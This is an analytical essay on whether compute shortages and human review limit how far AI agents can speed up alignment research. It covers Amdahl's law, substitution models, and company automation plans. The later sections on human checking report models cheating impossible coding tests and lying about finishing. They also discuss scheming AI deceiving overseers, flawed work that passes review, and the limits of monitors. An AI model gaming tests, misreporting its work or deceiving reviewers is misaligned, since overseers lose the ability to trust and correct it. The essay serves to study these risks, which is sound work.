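# Will Compute and Human-Review Bottlenecks Limit How Much AI Can Speed Up Alignment Research?

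## How a slow step limits automated research, and what the AI companies plan

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable, whether or not they are safer. People still direct both, but AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, already do much of the coding. The leading AI companies plan to hand them more of the research itself.

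Automated research is attractive for alignment because so few people work on it. About 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did in 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Agents could multiply that workforce, but also the much larger one that makes AI more powerful. If capabilities research speeds up and alignment research does not, companies will build stronger systems while understanding less and less about how to control them. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use agents, that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

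How much automation can speed up either kind of research depends on its slowest necessary steps. Critics of the companies' plans point mostly to running experiments, which takes scarce computing power ("compute"), and having people check the results. Either step might impose a hard limit, matter only once everything else is fast, or be a problem that engineers can work around.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-week project

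A machine-learning project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, writing code, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what follows from them. AI speeds up some of these steps more than others. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research work (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

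The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 what uneven acceleration does to a total. His subject was machines with many processors, but the arithmetic fits any process with parts:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, s is the factor by which that part became faster, and S is the speed-up of the whole. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, but the remaining share of the time, 1 − p, stays the same, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

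A hypothetical ten-week project has one week of ideas (choosing the question and deciding what follows), four of coding, three of experiments and two of human checking. If AI makes coding 20 times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 20, so S is 1/(0.6 + 0.02), or about 1.6. When several steps speed up by different factors, S is the original ten weeks divided by the project's new total length.

| Weeks spent on | At the start | Coding 20× faster | Ideas 20× faster too | Experiments 10× faster too |
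|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Human checking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.2 | 5.25 | 2.55 |
| Speed-up | 1× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.9× |

Checking takes two weeks of the ten-week project, so the speed-up can't exceed 5×, even if every other step takes no time. Before the other steps get faster, halving the checking time would make the project only 1.1 times faster. By the last column, checking takes nearly four-fifths of the time, and halving it would raise the speed-up from 3.9× to about 6.5×.

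Alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even with identical tools if its results take longer to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capabilities project needs only half a week of checking because a benchmark score can answer most questions. The accelerations in the table would then make that project about eight times faster, roughly double the speedup of the project that needs two weeks of checking.

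All this rests on a fixed list of steps that researchers carry out one after another, always in the same way. Real laboratories reorganise when costs change. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, proposes ways to economise on research taste, the judgement about which ideas deserve pursuit. Models could try a great many ideas, including ones that a person with good taste would skip, and researchers could then filter the findings and have models replicate the interesting ones many times. Cheap machine labour would stand in for scarce human judgement. (Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, and the dispute over compute turns largely on its value.)

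Reorganisation can also make the slow step slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites Amdahl's law and reports, as an example, that human review became a new bottleneck once AI let engineers produce more code. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. In the ten-week example, the extra code to review might stretch the two weeks of checking to three or four.

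The formula also doesn't cover laboratories that run many projects in parallel. Twenty groups of agents might finish twenty projects in the time one group takes to finish one, even though no single project gets shorter. But if the same people have to check all twenty, the projects queue for review, which again limits how many get done. A reviewer who needs two weeks per project can check about 26 a year, however many arrive.

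### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

The best-known early plan to automate alignment research is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They reasoned that existing methods depend on people judging what an AI does, and that people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. After building the automated researcher, the team would use vast amounts of compute to scale up the researcher's work and, in repeated steps, align superintelligence, which is AI far more able than any person.

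Getting the first such researcher right involved three pieces of work. The team needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help judge other AI systems. It needed to validate the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for suspicious structure inside the model. It also planned to stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques detected them.

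OpenAI gave the team four years, which put the deadline in mid-2027, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by the date of the announcement. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI specified in a footnote that a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community, so people would still have to weigh the evidence however fast the automated researchers worked.

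The description of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, calls the machine researcher "trustworthy" as well as human-level, and the requirement of trustworthiness troubled critics. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argued that AI systems able and empowered enough to help much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so a good deal of alignment work has to be done before anyone can use them safely. Critics also pointed out that a machine able to do alignment research could do capabilities research too, which might well be easier for it.

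Leike replies that people first need only build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to trust with it, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. At that level, he argues, people can still read and understand the model's work. The disagreement is over whether such a stage exists and lasts long enough to be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, is far from confident about aligning superhuman AI, but told Transformer that if progress speeds up there are no better options.

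The programme never got far enough to settle the matter. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute. If they were right, the alignment researchers ran short of compute because of a management decision, since the company had already secured the chips.

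### What OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to automate

OpenAI now has a broader target. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, reasoning that such a system can also serve as an alignment researcher. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a good deal of help, and a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In terms of the ten-week project, OpenAI has handed over much of the coding and some of the experimental work. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

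In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, says the most urgent of OpenAI's three priorities is to build the automated researcher, iterate with it on the alignment problem and find ways for people to stay involved. He adds that the company has passed up improvements in mathematical research because automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, seemed more pressing. OpenAI gave no figure for any of this work comparable to its earlier 20% pledge. A general-purpose researcher can work on either alignment or self-improvement, so the balance between them will depend on what the company assigns it.

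Pachocki also expects AI progress in general to be limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring of what their models are doing. If companies actually wait to scale up until they trust their monitoring, a slow step in safety work would also slow capabilities work, so the gap between the two could not grow without bound. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that the strongest argument in Pachocki's essay for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, yet the essay also calls for voluntary slowdowns.

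At Anthropic, where Leike now leads alignment science, the plan is closer to the original Superalignment idea, though he expects the automated researcher to arrive through a series of small improvements to existing models. By early 2026, he wrote, the company's Claude models were writing almost all of the alignment team's research code, running standard jobs such as evaluations mostly on their own, auditing other models for bad behaviour and doing most of the reading of transcripts. He thought research taste was the part that might resist automation, but he was not very worried, because decisions that depend on it take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If they took a twentieth of that time and were the only step that could not be sped up, Amdahl's law would still allow research to go up to 20 times faster. But the team now chooses among a human-sized number of results, and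 the fraction would rise if agents produced many times more.

Anthropic has since built automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments by themselves. It introduced the idea in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asking whether models can help alignment research in the way they already help develop their successors. In August the company applied AARs to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, to try to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Anthropic says it will next study the method on production-grade models and improve Claude's ability to measure subtle failures. It also says automated alignment post-training could become practical in the near term. For AI development as a whole, the company thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the work while people still set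 directions and judge results. Google DeepMind has been more guarded, saying only that alignment research should be automated "when feasible", as quoted in Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

### Forecasts of AI doing AI research

Company leaders' dates refer to different events. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). That is a target for a product, with no probability attached. The Decoder described the product at the time as a fully autonomous system able to run independent research projects, but in 2026 OpenAI described the researcher as working under human supervision, which leaves a human step in the process.

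In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds his figure of 30% by 2027. Clark is describing a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that one could ask it to make a better version of itself and it would do so. His main argument is that the field advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at this sort of work.

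Clark's forecast covers what AI systems will be able to do, but not how quickly they will do it. A system that could design its successor without help might still wait months for the chips to train it. The forecast also doesn't imply that the successor would be safe. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of models. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. This is a reason to keep checking models between generations, even when checking is the slowest remaining step.

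Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that he strongly expects the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He gave no timeframe for it more specific than "the next few years".

Forecasters outside the companies moved their forecasts earlier that autumn, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. As recently as that August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below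 50%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Altman's most recent prediction, from December 2026, is about science in general. He said that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, but that institutions and computing power would hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*.

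## Does a fixed supply of computing power cap the speed-up?

Others besides Altman expect computing power to hold research back. Economists and AI forecasters have argued about how much it will, nearly always with capabilities research in mind. They mostly want to know whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and so accelerates AI progress without any added hardware. If a shortage of chips rules this out, alignment researchers will have more time to keep up.

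### The sceptics' case

Machine learning researchers can't reliably work out on paper whether a change to a training method will help, so they try it, and every trial uses chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Once agents have written all the code and reduced the compute each trial needs as far as they can, extra agents would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

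After that, progress would slow down. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips the pace falls. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, relies heavily on this argument and estimates that the feedback loop from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop too weak at present, but by less. In their calibration, each unit of extra capability adds about 9% to research productivity, and the loop would need 15% to sustain itself.

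Epoch AI earlier estimated that a software explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* raises the compute objection that research also needs data from experiments, and that effort and data are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. It notes that, of the software fields it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. It concedes that this doesn't show how strongly the two depend on each other.

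Epoch AI's writers also argue that decades of automating researchers' programming, first with software libraries and then with coding assistants, brought only marginal gains. That argument has held up less well, given METR's estimate that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its historical rate.

Two prominent sceptics, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, used to run Epoch AI and left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), an interview with Patel, they predicted human-level AI in 2045 or later and doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has become less dismissive. In November 2026 he gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a loop would begin in which AI makes about ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of compute. In *AI researchers debate what we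 should do next*, Patel (2026) reports Erdil's estimate as around 20% for an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The standard way to model two inputs that partly replace each other is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α, which is between 0 and 1, and ρ sets how easily labour can substitute for compute. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. σ is below 1 when ρ is negative.

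Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, leaving

Y = α^(1/ρ)

The pace never exceeds this value, however many researchers a company adds. When ρ = −1, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with compute as the part that isn't sped up. When ρ = 0, the function becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. The table uses α = 0.5, as Tom Davidson does in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the most detailed reply to the sceptics.

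| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000× the labour | Pace with 100,000× the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | 316× | none |

Epoch AI cites as an example an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That is close to the value in the row with a ceiling of about 6×, and Epoch AI considers it low enough to stop an explosion before efficiency has improved tenfold. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current pace.

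The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which gets much less attention than ρ. At ρ = −0.4, raising α from a half to two-thirds would lower the ceiling from 5.7× to about 2.8×.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A factory may need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-working AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

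The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for their intelligence or speed, and research depends heavily on both. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This is a small sample of guesses, but it suggests that people in the field don't think compute alone determines how fast research goes.

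Next, he disputes the assumption that the scarce input is fixed. Researchers need experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that count are near-frontier ones, run at a sizeable fraction of the scale of the largest current training runs. Better algorithms don't make those more plentiful if companies use the savings to train bigger or better models.

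Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller trials. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. This history is good evidence against a strict limit, though a growing research workforce may have made up for some of the lost experiments. Extrapolation is harder to rely on, because some techniques that help small models do nothing for large ones or harm them, and a model as weak as GPT-2 would probably have been useless for developing tool use or long chains of reasoning.

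Davidson gives the most weight to two other considerations. First, AI developers need only one good route to better systems, and some routes use little compute, such as improving the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, generating better training data, or stopping unpromising experiments early. Second, the ceilings look too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited cognitive labour, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. The inference is only as reliable as those intuitions, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

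If he is right about the range, compute would slow progress much only late on. Even so, the gap between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 in the table is already threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold, and sixteenfold once it has grown a hundred-thousandfold.

Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He calls the numbers very tentative and the piece a rough research note. His estimate is not far from Erdil's 10–20%, although they define the event differently.

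### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the maximum speed without using a number from manufacturing. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, equivalent to running 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
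| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | None above today's median | Like a leading AI company's | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers match the best people, run 50 times faster and exist in 200,000 copies. Its "50 years" is one calendar year as those researchers would experience it. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in at most about a tenth of its time. AutomatedCorp has a similar kind of advantage over NormalCorp, with a larger increase in staff, so he infers a speed-up of at least roughly 10×, with a best guess of around 20×. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp barely faster, has to explain why today's level of labour is special.

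AI companies presumably divide their money between chips and staff so that an extra dollar does about as much good on either. Starting from that balance, cutting labour hurts far more than adding labour helps. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where cutting the water a hundredfold ruins the crop but increasing it a hundredfold helps little.

Under the CES formula, cutting labour could slow progress far more than adding labour speeds it up. SlowCorp has 250 times fewer hours of labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, SlowCorp would make progress about 57 times more slowly than NormalCorp with the same compute, but AutomatedCorp would be only about 5 times faster. (This ignores differences in staff quality and the difficulty of dividing work among many people.) So somebody could share Greenblatt's intuition about SlowCorp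 and still expect a low limit on the speed-up from automation.

Greenblatt replies that the mix of compute and labor has never been stable. Research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, and neither input stopped being useful. Companies also can't hire employees who work much faster at any price, so today's balance isn't necessarily the best one. He adds that researchers on a planet of slower thinkers could wrongly conclude that a company like NormalCorp would have little advantage over their own.

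The seven orders of magnitude address the claim that raw compute is the bottleneck, but not the claim that near-frontier experiments are, because the number of those experiments didn't grow nearly as much. The comparison also makes AutomatedCorp look better than it should. Today's research methods developed around projects lasting months, so a company suddenly restricted to a week would do worse than one that had always worked that way. Some of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change.

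### An attempt to measure substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. Over that time compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers substitute easily for each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The size of that response gives an estimate of σ.

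Their model shows why σ = 1 is such an important threshold. They write the growth of algorithm quality A as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together through the CES function, λ allows for duplicated work, and φ captures whether proportional improvements get harder to find (φ below 1) or easier (above 1). When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, so an explosion requires φ above 1. In that case a constant team of human researchers could set one off without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition loosens to φ + λ > 1, which might well hold.

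With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ = 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

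Both results come from the same spending data. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price per calculation fell, which means they were substituting towards it. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. If compute is priced per experiment instead, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, as if they couldn't do without it. In this version, more efficient algorithms don't ease the compute constraint, because they make compute go further by the same proportion in experiments and in frontier training.

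Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right because their data are too weak. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. You's estimate is far higher, with experiments taking nine times as much compute as final training runs. Some of the gap may come from what each source counts as research, but nobody outside the companies seems to know the ratio with any confidence.

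The optimistic result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the raw-compute estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, but with α = 0.5 that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace and would hardly matter for years. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Pachocki, Clark and Davidson, describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say more data are needed on whether experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs.

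### What forecasters have assumed

Without a measurement, forecasting models use borrowed values or judgement. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early formal treatment of how quickly AI could take off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) places it among models that set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy. Those values are low, but in models of this type the limit on the speed-up rises as AI takes over more tasks.

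Tadepalli's model produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. He deliberately leaves out the compute used for experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so his result isn't evidence about whether experiments are the bottleneck.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a far larger speed-up. Its progress multipliers, which compare research speed with and without AI help, rise from 5× to around 1,000×. With compute fixed and α = 0.5, reaching 1,000× would require ρ of about −0.1 or higher, which is above every economic estimate Davidson lists. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its dates, most recently making them earlier. In his November 2026 conversation with Erdil, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not, and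 that large acceleration would probably follow.

### How to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and AI labour, then compare how much each team improves a training method. The amounts would have to differ enormously. With ten times the labour and the same chips, the CES formula with α = 0.5 gives a pace of 2.4× at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2× at ρ = 0, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide that difference. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are about 5× and 32×. Nobody could hire enough people for such a trial, but a company could now use AI agents for much of the labour.

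The trial would also have to determine whether near-frontier experiments are necessary. Some teams would work only with small models while others had access to large ones, and the company would then test every team's best ideas close to frontier scale. If the ideas from small models held up, researchers could rely on small experiments, and the higher estimates of σ would seem more plausible. Only a handful of companies have the chips to run the final tests, since these would be near-frontier experiments.

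## Does human checking set the pace?

With enough chips, agents could produce far more results than people have time to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment team has 100 reviewer-hours a week and needs 10 hours to check each result. It can check at most 10 a week, however many its agents produce. Doubling the reviewers would let the team keep up with 20 results a week, but keeping up with 20,000 would take 5,000 people working full-time. The team would do better to cut the hours per result, for instance by having AI systems do the first reading.

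All of this assumes that 10 hours is enough to tell good work from bad. Suppose instead that a fifth of the results are sound, and that reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones but also 60% of the unsound ones. Then only 27% of the approved results are sound. Hiring more reviewers would increase the number of approved results, but still only 27% of them would be sound. Requiring three approvals per result would raise the share to 46% if reviewers made mistakes independently. But people with similar training tend to miss the same errors, and if all three always missed the same ones, the share would stay at 27%.

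A team can lack the hours to review results or a reliable way to check them. Adding reviewers mostly helps with the shortage of hours. Either problem slows research only if the company waits for review. A company that acts on unreviewed results can move as fast as its AI agents do, but it won't know which results are right.

### Plausible work that is wrong

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worries most about "slop", alignment work that looks plausible but is wrong. In his account, a company asks an early, capable AI how to align a much stronger one. The AI has learned to give answers that people approve of, and it returns a proposal with a flaw that nobody at the company knows enough to notice. The company then builds the stronger system. A monitor for deliberate deception wouldn't catch the problem, because the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

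In an example from biology, Wentworth found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. He attributes the difference to a wrong assumption about what one of the experiments measures. A researcher can usually check this explanation if an AI suggests it, but has no comparable way to check the AI's reply if it reads the paper and says nothing is missing.

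Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that it is safe to ask an AI to solve alignment. He argues that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence could also outmanoeuvre the people asking, so they would have to trust it before they had the solution that could justify their trust. He also argues that its answers would be too hard to verify. Developers can train an AI to give good answers only where they can recognise them, and elsewhere they end up rewarding whatever convinces them.

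Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's general statement of its case, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

If MIRI is right, checking is a barrier that extra reviewers won't remove. OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on MIRI being wrong about this, at least for an AI no better than a human researcher.

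### Misleading safety assessments without scheming

An automated programme could also fail with fairly well-behaved agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agents aren't scheming, meaning that they don't deliberately deceive their overseers in pursuit of goals the overseers would reject. In the programme it describes, each generation of agents helps people study how to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

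Some of the work behind that estimate is hard to check because it has no clear scoring rule and human judgement about it is unreliable. Researchers cannot safely let a dangerous model act freely to see what it does, so they use honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous model.

People get such judgements wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect that errors in AI-generated research would be harder to catch:

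- Training for human approval weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to go wrong together, so their findings are less independent than those of separate human researchers.

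They add that the volume of AI research could push reviewers into reading it too quickly.

In the earlier example, reviewers approved 90% of sound work and 60% of unsound work. If training for approval raised the second figure to 90%, their approval would carry no information about whether work was sound. Some current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The testers could easily identify those cases because they knew that no honest solution existed, an advantage that reviewers of open-ended alignment research wouldn't have.

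Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but that may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much the shared theory matters. At first, the model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. A study always looks reassuring if the model is safe, but only a third of the time if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring studies then reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten studies would then look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 11. Ten more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

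In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors like this. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. An alignment team, however, might discover its mistake only after the company had deployed a misaligned system.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable, and so keep up with the danger. Some forecasters have relied on that assumption to predict a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen.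 A company can start another thousand agents in a day, but it needs far longer to find people who can judge their work and to agree on who may stop a release. If it leaves those jobs until the critical period begins, it could spend much of the period on them.

### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), shares many of these worries but thinks safe automation has a real chance. One reason is that people can judge research by how it was produced as well as by reading it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and the peer review. Similarly, an employer can rely on code checks that catch only innocent mistakes if there is good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

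People can study how an AI model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. The result helps them estimate how far to trust the model on level 3. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could add evidence. Carlsmith concedes that a scheming AI could defeat the behavioural tests, and perhaps the inspection tools.

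He also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they can check whether a number, such as a model's error in predicting text, has improved. Ordinary empirical science is less clear-cut, but researchers keep correcting it with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, no test is available by the time people need to decide, so they can only think and argue.

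Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the empirical part of alignment research. Much of it is ordinary experimental work, such as testing whether a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways. Researchers can run these experiments at computer speed, often with less compute than capabilities experiments need. Companies that want to automate biology or physics will have to solve similar evaluation problems, though possibly too late to help with alignment.

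He worries much more about conceptual alignment research, which includes identifying new threats and combining different kinds of evidence into a safety case. People have a weak record of settling such questions. Capabilities teams can usually try again after a mistake, but a team with a flawed safety case may not get another chance.

He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve ways of checking the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce those results.

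Carlsmith has also replied to Wentworth that capabilities researchers face the same difficulty, since they can't be sure that an AI has suggested the best new model architecture it could. This is a fair answer to the claim that alignment research is worse off, but it does less to remove the underlying worry. A company that misses a better architecture loses some progress, while missing a flaw in a safety argument could be disastrous.

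Carlsmith also suggests that review needn't hold up the research, because agents could keep working while people read the results and step in only when they find a problem. The team with 100 reviewer-hours and 20,000 results a week could read ten a week. If 1% of the results are flawed and the team picks ten at random, it has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one flawed result. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to read about 300 results, which would take 30 weeks, while other agents built on the flawed work. The team would need a better way to choose what to read, probably with help from other AI systems.

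### Debate as a way to check more

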